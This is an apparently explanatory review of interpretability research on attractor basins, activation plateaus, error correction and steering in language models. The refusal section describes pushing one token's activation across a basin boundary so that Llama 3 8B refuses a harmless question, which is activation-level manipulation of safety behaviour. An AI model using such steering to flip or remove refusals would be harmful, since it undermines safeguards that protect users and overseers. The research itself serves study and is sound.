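Liang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 1,600 invented facts, each pairing an identifier such as E000836 with a five-digit code. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, in different components to see which could hold the facts. After training on 53 differently worded prompts, the model recalled every code with adapters in the MLPs, but only 12% with adapters in the query and key weights of attention. This fits the idea that fixed memories are more likely to be in the MLPs than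 in attention. However, a serious side effect of the MLP adapters was that the model could no longer read a code given in the prompt.

Liang and colleagues define the centre of a fact's basin as the average final-layer activation over several prompts that ask for it. For a new question, they measure the distance to the nearest centre just before the model produces the first digit. This distance averaged 22 for facts the model had learned and 133 for identifiers it had never seen, with no overlap between the two groups. The uncertainty in the model's output was much less reliable, since a threshold that caught every hallucination would also have rejected 99.5% of the correct answers. On 196 ordinary factual questions, with no adapter, distance again separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

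Distance from familiar states may thus be a useful warning sign, but it isn't evidence of attraction, because any model that represents similar questions similarly will put a familiar question near the average of its variants. Liang and colleagues argue that the fixed points of the layers are exactly what the model has memorised, but the layers have different weights, so they need not share any fixed points. A basin of attraction should also keep its states together as later layers update them. In a version of the model with a newly trained adapter, distance separated known from unknown identifiers perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but the AUROC had fallen to 0.725 by the final layer.

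The closest thing to a displacement test in this work adds random noise to the input embeddings while the model produces the code. The noise level is the standard deviation in each coordinate, given as a percentage of the embedding's length. The MLP adapter trained on varied prompts made no errors at levels up to 0.5%, made errors about 6% of the time at 1%, and nearly always made them at 2%. With 2,048 coordinates, the full noise vector is about 45 times as long as the standard deviation in each coordinate, so these levels correspond to roughly 23%, 45% and 90% of the embedding's length. The adapter therefore tolerates substantial noise and then fails sharply, much like a plateau. However, the experiment measures only whether the answer is right, so it can't show that the activation itself recovered.

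The results for unseen identifiers also complicate the idea of a missing basin. Of the trajectories from 60 such questions, Liang and colleagues describe 31 as captured by another fact's basin, while the other 29 wandered. The captured trajectories produced more confident answers. If they were captured in this way, hallucination would often mean falling into the wrong basin. But when a made-up code matched one the model had memorised, that code belonged to the nearest stored fact only about 16% of the time. Liang and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the output layer's bias toward codes it has been trained to produce.

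*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that hallucinations occupy a wide, stable basin and correct answers a fragile one. At layer 20, changing the activation at any single generation step turned a correct answer into a hallucination 58% to 67% of the time. The reverse change corrected at most 29% of hallucinations, compared with a baseline of 10%. But because there are many more wrong answers than right ones, spoiling a correct answer would be easier than fixing a wrong one in almost any system that has to produce one particular answer, even one without basins.

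### Tokens that gather into clusters

Researchers have also studied whether the tokens of a text are drawn toward one another. *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* describes and tests a theory by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet in which each token is a point on a sphere. Attention moves every token toward a weighted average of the others, with the most similar tokens weighted most heavily. The theory assumes that the query, key and value matrices leave the token vectors unchanged, so attention can only pull tokens together, and eventually they all merge into one point.

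When attention is sharp, nearby tokens converge much faster than distant ones. In a simple example with two tokens, each layer adds the attention average to both and rescales them to length 1. With β = 10 in the softmax, tokens that start 10 degrees apart are 5.4 degrees apart after one layer. Tokens that start 60 degrees apart are still 59.7 degrees apart, because each gives the other a weight of less than 1%. Nearby tokens therefore form clusters quickly, but these clusters are metastable, meaning that they last for a long time before they merge.

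The test covered four sizes of GPT-2, plus BERT and two versions of ALBERT, which are older models from Google. The prompts included prose, code and mathematical notation. Clusters formed and persisted across consecutive layers in every trained model, but not in a version of ALBERT with random weights. In GPT-2 small, between 87% and 97% of token pairs in long prompts reached a cosine similarity above 0.9.

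The experiments gave less support to the theory's explanation of why tokens merge. The theory requires a particular energy to rise at every step, but in the trained models it fell at some point for every prompt and attention sharpness tested. Some layers must therefore do something other than pull tokens together, and learned value matrices can push them apart. The theory also predicts that tokens merge faster in higher dimensions, but they merged more slowly in the larger ALBERT model than in the smaller one.

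A high cosine can also arise without any attraction. If the layers add the same vector of length 10 to every token, two tokens whose original vectors have length 3 and are at right angles to each other and to the added vector will have a cosine of 0.92, even though the difference between them has not changed. Trained models do give their activations a large shared component, so subtracting the average before measuring similarity would be a useful check.

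Even if tokens attract one another, the result is about the distances between tokens in one run. The attraction would help a displaced token recover only if its neighbours pulled it back to where it had been, but attention contributed little to plateaus in the GPT-2 Large freezing experiment. More recent theory drops some of the simplifying assumptions. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) finds that a token can get stuck partway to its destination when attention changes quickly enough over time. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) studies how training can move tokens out of the clustered state.

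### Models that repeat one block

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. Several newer language models, called looped or recurrent-depth models, similarly run one block of layers many times before producing a token. The usual definition of an attractor then applies across depth without adjustment. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats stable fixed points as desirable for reasoning, because a state near one will converge instead of oscillating or diverging when the model runs for more iterations.

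Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described one such model, Huginn, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Its first layers turn the text into a vector e for each token. The repeated block starts from a random state and receives e at every repeat, a technique called input injection. Its last layers turn the final state into a prediction.

A system with one number shows what input injection does:

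x(next) = 0.5 x + e

If e is 1, the fixed point is 2. A state that starts at 10 moves to 6, 4 and 3, and one that starts at 0 moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so three repeats shrink the gap between them from 10 to 1.25. If e is 3, every state converges to 6 instead, so the limit depends on the input e but not on the starting state.

Huginn behaves in broadly this way. Geiping and colleagues ran it for 128 repeats and found that the states of many tokens settled at a fixed point, while others orbited or drifted steadily in one direction. States took longer to settle at important points in a question. When they started the block from different random states, the same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared. This independence from the starting state is much clearer evidence of return than anything measured in an ordinary transformer.

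In these examples, Huginn also doesn't pass the test for separate end states, because the states for a given text have one destination, which differs from text to text. A Hopfield network has several stable states under the same conditions, so a large enough push can leave it in a new one. A single push to Huginn's state might fade, however large it is. In the one-number example, adding 1 to the state once has almost no effect after ten repeats, while adding 1 at every repeat moves the fixed point by 2. Steering a looped model may therefore depend less on the size of the push than on whether it is applied at every repeat.

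In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured convergence in four looped models on 256 mathematics problems. States in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama quickly approached fixed points. Each layer inside the repeated block had its own fixed point, so the state went through the same cycle on every repeat. The states kept drifting in the fourth model, Ouro, which has no input injection.

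Blayney and colleagues found orbits and drifts in only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens, or 0.14% with a long system prompt. These percentages depend on thresholds they set by eye. Their method counts a token as converged if its state keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state for 90% of the repeats, so an orbit that stays within about 18 degrees of the final state can be counted as a fixed point.

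Small changes between repeats also don't prove that a state is converging. In Ouro, the change from one repeat to the next becomes small, but the state never settles. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on similarly shrink toward zero, yet their sum grows without limit. Cosine similarity can also mislead because it ignores length. In some untrained models without input injection, the state keeps growing until each update hardly changes its direction, which looks like convergence.

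Architecture explains part of the difference between the models. In randomly initialised networks, Blayney and colleagues found that input injection produced stable fixed points with most kinds of normalization, and that no network was stable without input injection. They also trained small versions of Parcae in which a number, ρ, multiplies the state carried over from one repeat to the next. They used at most 16 repeats in training. The model remained stable for 128 repeats with ρ at 0.25, but with ρ at 1 the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 repeats.

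Training also affects whether a looped model's state settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models with exactly five repeats. Running them for 64 repeats raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 25% when the training signal had passed back through all five repeats, but by at most 2% when it had passed back through only the last two. If a model always stops at the same depth, training does little to encourage a state that would remain stable under further repeats. Some models are therefore designed to converge, such as those in *Solve the Loop* (2026), which repeat a block until its output nearly stops changing.

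An ordinary transformer lacks most of the conditions that produce fixed points in looped models. Its layers have different weights, it always stops at the same depth, it doesn't receive the input again along the way, and its residual connection acts like ρ = 1. Researchers made the looped version of Llama from an ordinary Llama model, so displacing the same activations by the same amount in both would show how much of the attraction comes from the loop.

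## Explanations of plateaus that do not require attractors

An ordinary transformer lacks the repeated updates that make a looped model settle, yet it still has plateaus. These could be a by-product of giving correct answers, or of filtering out the noise that arises when features overlap. The layers might also correct small moves away from the surface on which natural activations lie. All three explanations predict a flat response to small pushes, but they differ in which pushes should break the plateau first and in what happens to a push that has no visible effect.

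### Ordinary robustness

Lawrence Chan, a co-author of the theory that Heimersheim and Mendel were testing, objected in a comment under their post that two ordinary facts already predict plateaus. The first is that the model behaves correctly on text like its training data, and correct behaviour rarely depends on small variations in the input. Chan's example is a test question that follows five solved ones. Replacing those five with others would change the activations slightly, but a model that answers correctly either way can't change its output much. The second fact is that training doesn't enforce the same consistency around a vector that no text would produce.

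The model also reads information from an activation along particular directions. In a space with many dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to any one of these directions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a random push of length 1 typically changes the reading along a given direction by about 0.04, while a push of the same length along that direction changes it by 1. Chan concluded that the experiments were mainly a sanity check on the method and didn't favour any theory of superposition.

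Heimersheim agreed about superposition but replied that correct behaviour "doesn't explain how the model manages to not be sensitive". Something has to stop a disturbance in an early layer from spreading. Heimersheim doubted that KL divergence would stay so flat just because the top answer had a large lead over the others. The last-layer test described earlier had ruled out the final conversion into probabilities as the cause, so the layers in between must pass on less of a disturbance when the starting activation is natural. Heimersheim suggested that thresholds might be involved. A ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so a disturbance too small to make the input positive doesn't change the output.

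Heimersheim called this "error correction", but a unit that does not respond to a perturbation leaves it in the residual stream. A later unit with a lower threshold could still respond to it.

Chan's two facts produce a plateau only if the model has some such nonlinearity. If the model only took linear readings, the response to a random push would be weak but would grow in proportion to the push, with no flat stretch or jump. The argument from correct behaviour does not cover random pushes, because it applies only to variations that occur in real text, such as a different set of solved examples.

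Ordinary training seems to produce the necessary bends. *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2023) reports that networks trained on simple tasks magnify areas along their decision boundaries, as the classifiers mentioned earlier did. A language model also chooses between classes, the possible next tokens, so the same stretching could produce its plateaus. The result comes from simple tasks, though, and state-of-the-art architectures would require more efficient and numerically stable algorithms, according to the paper.

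If plateaus come from ordinary robustness, their width should depend on how much variation the correct answer tolerates. They should be narrow for a digit in a sum and wide for an adjective in a casual description. Basins of attraction could vary in the same way, so widths alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Measurements of the residual stream could rule out basins of attraction, by showing that small pushes persist through all the layers, but not ordinary robustness. Even if the layers remove the pushes, robustness could be the reason that training produced this behaviour.

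### Noise from overlapping features

The theory behind the original experiments starts from superposition, in which a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network could compute with these features as well as store them. In the paper's model, each feature is either present or absent, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the features present. The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

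Because the directions overlap, every reading contains some noise. Suppose that any two feature directions have a dot product of 0.1 or −0.1, and that five features are present. The reading for an absent feature should be 0, but each of the five adds 0.1 or −0.1 to it. If the signs are random, the reading is typically off by about 0.22, and at worst by 0.5.

Computing with noisy readings makes the noise worse. A single unit can check whether two features are both present by computing

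ReLU(x + y − 1)

which gives 1 if x and y are both 1, and 0 if either is 0. If both readings are 1.1, the result is 1.2, so the error has doubled. Two results of 1.2 fed into another such unit give 1.4, and two of those give 1.8. After three steps the error is nearly as large as the signal. Hänni and colleagues warn that errors could grow exponentially with depth in this way.

Their remedy is to put a correction layer after each computing layer. It is built from the function

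round(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

which is 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, with a steep slope in between. A reading of 0.22 becomes 0 and a reading of 0.8 becomes 1, but 0.4 only falls to 0.2. The full correction layer writes each feature it reads into a random set of neurons, as +1 or −1, and then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A neuron comes out wrong if the noise pushes it more than 1/3 from its proper value, or if three or more features that are present share it and add up to more than 2. Both are rare when few features are present at once. The rounded features leave the layer along new directions, which also overlap, so some noise remains, but less than before.

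With these layers, a network of width d can work with roughly d^1.5 features over many layers. For a width of 10,000, that would be about a million features, though the proof omits logarithmic factors that could change the number considerably.

The theory predicts a plateau in every direction, and a shorter one along features. With 20,000 features in random directions in 768 dimensions, a random push of length 1 changes the most affected reading by only about 0.15, which is below the 1/3 threshold, so rounding would erase it. A random push would need a length of about 2.2 to bring any absent feature to the threshold, whereas a push along a single feature needs only 1/3. Real dictionaries fit this idealized picture less well. When Heimersheim and Mendel put random directions into a sparse autoencoder, the directions activated between 10 and 20,000 features, most often around 30, though Heimersheim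 and Mendel weren't sure that this was a proper use of the autoencoder.

### How rounding differs from a stored memory

Rounding resembles an attractor network because repeatedly applying the round function moves every number below 0.5 to 0 and every number above 0.5 to 1. But the theory requires only one application at a time, between steps that change which features are present, so no state has to persist.

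Rounding also stabilizes far more states than a Hopfield network stores. Any small set of features is stable, whether or not that combination has occurred before. If five of 1,000 features are present at a time, there are about 8 trillion such sets. Having so many stable states would fit the finding that a barrier separates nearly every pair of natural activations.

Rounding can be tested by assembling activations from new combinations of the model's features. Rounding should protect these about as well as natural activations, while a network that stores particular activations should protect them less. Giglemiani and colleagues assembled activations from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small and found them less stable than natural ones. This counts against rounding if sparse autoencoders find the features the model really uses. If they don't, the test has yet to be carried out properly.

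The networks in the theory have no residual stream, so each layer's output replaces the previous activation, including any noise in it. A transformer's MLPs could instead apply thresholds to what they read from the residual stream and leave the noise in the stream. A plateau would appear in either case, so even clear evidence of thresholds wouldn't show that displaced activations return to an attractor.

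The opposition between adjacent layers seems to be a different process from rounding. In the propose-and-reject account of Patrawala and colleagues, opposition targets specific features, while rounding removes weak readings spread over many features. Neither process requires a basin of attraction, and a model could do both.

Hänni and colleagues describe the plateaus in GPT-2 as "weak evidence" for error correction, and acknowledge that real features may take more than two values and that many may not be sparse. It is also unsettled whether trained networks compute in superposition. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 functions, one for each input feature. Bhagat and colleagues argued that the network trained in the standard way mostly exploits a quirk of the task, a term that mixes the inputs. Ferreira da Silva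 and Heimersheim then showed that the network does compute in superposition when the training objective penalises the fourth power of each error instead of the square, which gives large errors much more weight. Whether small networks learn to compute in superposition therefore depends on the training objective.

### The superellipse study

If thresholds act on individual features, splitting a push between two features should make it less effective, because each feature receives only part of it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this in Gemma-2-9B and then in the five other models listed earlier. They took two directions, made them perpendicular to each other and to the activation, and rotated the activation toward mixtures of them:

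d(φ) = cos(φ) d₁ + sin(φ) d₂

At φ = 0° the push is entirely along the first direction, and at φ = 45° it is an even mixture of the first and second directions. The plateau-breaking angle α was recorded for each mixture.

In their model, the response depends on a score,

w₁ |v₁|^p + w₂ |v₂|^p

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them, and the exponent p describes how the parts combine. The plateau breaks when the score reaches a fixed value. If α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions on their own, this condition becomes

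(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

which is the equation of a superellipse. When p is 2 the boundary is an ordinary ellipse, and as p increases it bulges outward toward a rectangle.

Suppose that each direction breaks the plateau at 30 degrees on its own. For an even mixture the two terms are equal, so each must be 1/2, which gives

sin α = 0.707 × 2^(−1/p)

| Exponent p | Angle at which the even mixture breaks the plateau |
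|---|---|
| 2 | 30° |
| 2.4 | 32° |
| 3 | 34° |
| 3.4 | 35° |
| no limit | 45° |

At p = 2, only the total size of the push matters, so a mixture works as well as either direction alone. As p grows without limit, the directions' thresholds become independent, and the mixture must grow until one of its components is as large as a 30-degree push along a single direction.

### Why the exponent must exceed 2

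With p = 2, the response cannot be stronger along feature directions than along all their mixtures. If two perpendicular features each have a sensitivity of 1, a push of length 1 along either scores 1. An even mixture of the same length has a part of about 0.71 along each feature, so it also scores 0.71² + 0.71² ≈ 1. With p = 4, the mixture scores only 0.5.

When p is 2, unequal sensitivities can't make the sum and the difference of two perpendicular feature directions, scaled to length 1, both score lower than the weaker feature. The scores for these two mixtures always add up to the same total as the scores for the features themselves.

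Superposition makes the limitation more serious. With p = 2, the whole response reduces to a symmetric d × d matrix, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. This matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so it cannot single out the much larger number of feature directions that superposition requires. Exponents above 2 do not have this limit.

### What the study measured

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of candidate feature directions with directions that should have no special meaning. The contrastive directions were differences of means for 33 concepts, including gender, wealth, natural languages and programming languages. The MELBO directions came from a method that searches, without labelled texts, for pushes with a large effect on later activations. The SAE directions were those of the 33 features most active in a sample of web text.

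| Directions | Mean p in Gemma-2-9B | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The strictest control is the set of differences between unrelated texts, because these directions also come from real activations and differ from the contrastive ones only in lacking a shared concept. The contrastive directions are clearly above this control. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval nearly reaches 2 and overlaps the controls' intervals.

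For the contrastive directions, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the experimenters changed the model, the layers, the threshold, the source of text or the way they measured the response. When they rotated the directions gradually toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The effect is consistent but modest, amounting to two extra degrees of rotation in the example above.

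The true exponent may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this in a toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. The true features of this network are known, and directions along them gave a p between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. The network's weights were random apart from two scale factors that they tuned, and its units use the cube of tanh, which is almost flat near zero. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect thresholds where they exist, but it offers no evidence that training creates them.

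Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard an exponent of p > 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature. In preliminary experiments, they searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

The study makes a simple version of Chan's account less plausible, because a response that depends only on the size of the linear readings would give p = 2. But it doesn't establish superposition, because a model with fewer features than dimensions would also have an exponent above 2 if its units had thresholds. The 33 concepts are also far fewer than the thousands of dimensions in these models.

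The exponent does not rule out attractors either. In a memory that sends every state to the nearest stored pattern, a pattern might have two neighbours at a distance of 2 in perpendicular directions. A push of length 1 from that pattern straight toward either neighbour reaches the edge of its basin. A push midway between those directions has to be 1.41 long, because it approaches both edges at an angle. The basin therefore has a square corner, which corresponds to an infinite exponent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect broad basins of attraction, and argue for the narrower claim that models treat some directions differently from their mixtures.

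### The conflicting result for sparse autoencoders

An earlier post from the same line of research seems to conflict with this. Published three months before, in March 2026, it found that pushes along SAE features had about as little effect as random ones.

The later exponent of 2.28 doesn't contradict this, because the March experiment measured how far an activation must move in one direction to break the plateau, while the exponent compares a mixture with its two component directions after dividing out the model's sensitivity to each. Suppose two SAE directions each break the plateau only at 60 degrees, as late as a random direction might. With p = 2.28, their even mixture would break it at about 65 degrees. The model would be insensitive to both directions and slightly less sensitive to their mixture.

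The choice of features differed too. The March experiment mainly used the features most active on each test prompt, whereas the June study used those most active across 10,000 short texts, and only in Gemma. Measuring both quantities for the same features would show whether this difference matters. For now, the evidence that language models treat SAE features specially is much weaker than the evidence for contrastive directions.

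### Correction toward a manifold

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also raise the possibility that layers correct errors without using fixed feature directions. Natural activations may lie on a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and layers may move an activation back when a small push takes it off the surface. At any point on the manifold, tangent directions run along the surface and normal directions leave it at right angles. If the manifold had 40 dimensions in a residual stream of 4,096, the tangent part of a random push would have only about 10% of the push's length. Layers that removed the normal part would produce a long plateau.

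This is close to a continuous attractor. The main difference is that a transformer applies a different rule at each layer, so the manifold after layer 20 differs from the one after layer 10. Over a single run, the two accounts make nearly the same predictions for steering.

Correction toward a smooth manifold is easier to distinguish from separate point attractors. A small push along the manifold should last, while a point attractor would erase it. Concept directions have shorter plateaus than random ones, as the manifold account predicts if concept directions run partly along the manifold. But the sharp jump after the plateau needs a further explanation, such as a fold in the manifold or a gap between pieces of it. Finlayson and colleagues suggest a mix of the two accounts, in which very similar activations may share a low-dimensional manifold even though distinct ones occupy separate basins.

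The superellipse study doesn't exclude a manifold. For tiny pushes, a mixture of two tangent directions is also tangent, so a manifold would not make the model respond differently to the mixture than to either direction alone. But a rotation of 30 degrees is large enough that points toward Mandarin and points toward Python code might both lie near the manifold while points between them lie off it. The layers would then correct mixtures more strongly.

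The manifold and superposition accounts may describe the same process. *How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that if activations are sums of a few features in varying amounts, the set of possible activations is a manifold made of flat pieces that meet at edges. Removing faint readings of absent features would move an activation back onto one of these pieces. The accounts differ over features that are present. If features are strictly on or off, rounding also erases small changes in their strength, whereas a manifold of graded features preserves them.

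Another result from Mackey and colleagues complicates any account in which layers simply discard moves off the manifold. They studied the J-lens, a tool that uses the average Jacobian from one layer to the last to estimate which tokens an activation makes more likely. Restricting the Jacobian to tangent directions made the J-lens substantially worse, partly because the tangent contributions largely cancelled out in middle and late layers. If layers discarded off-manifold moves, the Jacobian would be close to zero in directions normal to the manifold, and removing those directions would have had little effect. Later layers evidently respond to off-manifold directions in a way that carries useful information. But the J-lens averages over many texts, and the test depends on an estimate of the tangent directions. In a small network whose geometry Mackey and colleagues knew, estimates from neighbouring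 activations were noisy, although a method that carried tangent directions forward from the input was accurate.

They also proved that, under some conditions, a network's response in normal directions can be changed without altering its output on any natural activation. To demonstrate this, they trained a small adapter that hid concepts from the J-lens while leaving the model's outputs the same. A model can therefore perform well on text without correcting off-manifold pushes. If models do correct them, something else must be the cause, perhaps that training generally tends to produce smooth functions.

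Larger moves off the manifold can do damage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that distances along the activation manifold match distances between the model's behaviours. It attributes the brittleness and incoherence of ordinary steering to moving activations in straight lines through a curved space. If layers return activations to the manifold, they must do so only for pushes below some size.

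### Following a push through the layers

The explanations make different predictions for pushes that are too small to break a plateau:

| Explanation | Small random push | Small push along a concept | New combination of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that only ignore noise | stays in the stream | stays in the stream | stable |
| Rounding that removes noise | disappears | disappears | stable |
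| Correction toward a manifold | mostly disappears | largely remains | stable if it lies on the manifold |
| Separate point attractors | disappears | disappears | moves to a learned state |

Checking the first two columns would require the layer-by-layer measurements described earlier. Chan's account is compatible with any of the four rows because it concerns why a model would learn to be robust, not which mechanism makes it robust.

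*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) comes close to such an experiment, in diffusion language models. These models refine a whole text over many denoising steps instead of writing it from left to right, and their activations contain a signal for how far the process has got. *Subliminal Clocks* altered this signal at layer 6 and tracked it through later layers with probes, which are simple readouts trained on the activations. By the final blocks, the reading was almost the same as in an undisturbed run, except after extreme changes. The later layers seem to have removed the change rather than failed to respond to it, whereas a simple manifold account would predict that a change along a direction with such a clear meaning persists. However, a probe reads only part of an activation, so the rest of the change could have survived undetected. The later layers may also have recomputed the correct value from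 the partly finished text, much as a fly uses its surroundings to correct its heading.

There is also evidence that some trace of a disturbance survives. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* describes a task in which the prompt contained two copies of a sentence and the activations of only one were disturbed. The models could identify the disturbed copy, so the layers had not erased all sign of the noise before it could affect the answer. The paper speculates that models track how far a sentence lies from the expected manifold. The result rules out only a correction that is both complete and immediate, because a layer could have recorded that something was wrong and then removed the noise itself.

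## Steering strength and the crossing of basin boundaries

Steering disturbs a model's activations in order to change how the later layers respond. If those layers pull activations into basins, a weak push should have no lasting effect, a slightly stronger one should change the behaviour suddenly, and one that is too strong should carry the activation past its target. Steered models often behave roughly like this, but a model without basins can too, so a threshold alone is weak evidence for basins.

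### What basins predict

The two-pattern network with β = 8, which follows the rule d(next) = tanh(4d), illustrates the prediction. It has attractors close to −1 and 1 and a boundary at 0. In this example, −1 represents complying with a request, 1 represents refusing it, and the state starts near −1. A push of 0.9 moves the state to −0.1, and the next three updates take it to −0.38, −0.91 and −1.00. A push of 1.1 moves it to 0.1, and the updates take it to 0.38, 0.91 and 1.00. A push of 0.9 therefore ends in compliance, just as a push of 0.1 would, while a push of 1.1 ends in refusal.

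The change is this sharp only if enough updates follow the push. Suppose one push stops 0.01 short of the boundary and another goes 0.01 past it. After one update the two states are only 0.08 apart, but after four they are at −0.98 and 0.98. If a transformer's layers act like this, steering at an early layer should have a sharper threshold than steering at a late one.

No push is too strong for this network, because every push above 1 ends at the same attractor. A push can overshoot only if another region lies beyond the target basin. This is true of the rule x(next) = x + 0.25 (x − x³), from the introduction to attractors, where the basin of 1 ends at about 2.2. Starting from −1, any push between 1 and 3.2 leads to 1. A push of 3.3 lands at 2.3, the next update takes the state to −0.17, and it then returns to −1. In a language model, the region beyond the target might belong to another behaviour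 or be one that no text leads to, where the layers produce nonsense. In both cases only a limited range of strengths is useful, and that range depends on where the activation starts.

The plateau-breaking angle of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim is one way to measure the lower edge, and similar rotations visibly change the text. They gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotated its activations at layer 2. With a rotation of 30 degrees toward poverty, the continuation was about a person with no money for food, and with 20 degrees toward femininity, it was about someone wearing earrings. With 30 degrees toward a mixture of the two, it was about a homeless woman. Mixtures break the plateau at larger angles than single concepts do, so steering toward two concepts at once should need slightly more total strength.

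### Refusal from a single token

Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each token of a response, they mapped how much the layers stretch the space around an activation. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", every activation lay in a basin, and many maps had a second, shallower basin on the refusal side. When it refused to answer "How do I poison someone?", the activations lay in a deep basin on the refusal side, and many maps had a shallow one on the compliance side.

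They then asked about the sky again and moved only the activation of the response's first token, placing it at the low point of the refusal basin. The model refused the harmless request. Most of the later tokens' activations also fell on the refusal side, even though the experimenters had not moved them. Refusal steering normally applies a weaker push to every token of the request and response, so a single stronger push had the same effect with less interference.

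This is what a threshold would produce, but a strong push could also make refusal likely without crossing any barrier, because the opening words of a refusal make the rest of it likely. The published maps also show only one harmless request. A more informative test would use many requests and push the first token to points just before and just after the barrier. If the barrier matters, refusals should begin between those two points.

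### English, Chinese and Greek

The effect is easier to count in languages with different scripts, because a single token is usually enough to identify the language. Finlayson and colleagues made difference-of-means steering vectors from Llama 3.1 8B's layer-16 activations on Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek. They then mapped the plane spanned by the English-to-Chinese and English-to-Greek vectors around six activations, two from each language, using layers 16 to 19.

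All six maps contained three low-expansion basins, and every activation lay in the basin of its own language. The English basin was by far the largest, and the Chinese and Greek basins took up the remaining space. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a hint that the model gives English, its main training language, a special place in a hierarchy. Measuring both directions from English does not explain the size of the English basin, because the differences between the three averages span the same plane whichever language is the starting point.

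They also rotated activations in the Chinese direction, with the preceding text removed, and recorded the model's most likely next token at each angle. The token was generally English in the first basin and Chinese in the second, so the map of the middle layers predicts roughly where the output will change language.

### Choosing a strength for each token

The adaptive method of Finlayson and colleagues chooses each token's strength from its own speed map:

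1. Rotate the activation in the Chinese direction, measure the speed of the output at each angle, and find the basin where the activation starts.
2. If there is another basin in the Chinese direction, choose the strength that puts the activation at the deepest speed minimum there, up to a maximum strength.
3. If there isn't, look in the opposite direction. A basin there often means that the output is already Chinese, so leave the activation alone.
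4. If there is no other basin in either direction, use a fixed strength. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

Finlayson and colleagues call the method parameter-free, although it needs a maximum strength, a choice of layers and, occasionally, the fixed strength. It also requires extra computation, because the layers must process many versions of each activation.

They compared it with the original steering vector and with the best fixed strength for 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. A fourth method, the oracle, used the strength that worked best in hindsight for each test token, which gives an upper limit. The tests used 10,000 other tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web text, with Wikipedia pages removed. The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the model's most likely output was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining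 outputs, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

| Method | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, FineWeb | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 17.16 | 18.74 | 59.23 | 58.61 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 11.18 | 8.18 | 68.07 | 74.81 |
| Adaptive | 10.55 | 6.61 | 69.10 | 77.94 |
| Oracle | 4.43 | 3.92 | 79.13 | 82.36 |

On FineWeb, the adaptive method reduced non-Chinese output by 1.6 percentage points and increased Chinese output by 3.1 points compared with the tuned fixed strength. Finlayson and colleagues report these changes in relative terms, as a 19% reduction and a 4% increase. On Wikipedia, the corresponding gains were 0.6 and 1.0 points. All the differences were statistically significant, but tuning the fixed strength had already improved results much more.

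The adaptive method closed about 40% of the gap between the tuned strength and the oracle on FineWeb, but only 9% on Wikipedia. The oracle has an unfair advantage, because with hindsight it can pick a strength that works for one token only by chance. Even the oracle could not make every token Chinese, since some activations, mostly from partway through a word, continued in English at any strength. Despite the oracle's advantage, the adaptive method should have come closer to it on Wikipedia if landing at the bottom of the right basin were nearly all that mattered.

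Finlayson and colleagues interpret the larger gain on FineWeb as a sign that basins generalise better than a fixed strength. But the strength they tuned on Wikipedia may have been slightly wrong for web text. Retuning it on FineWeb would show how much of the advantage remains.

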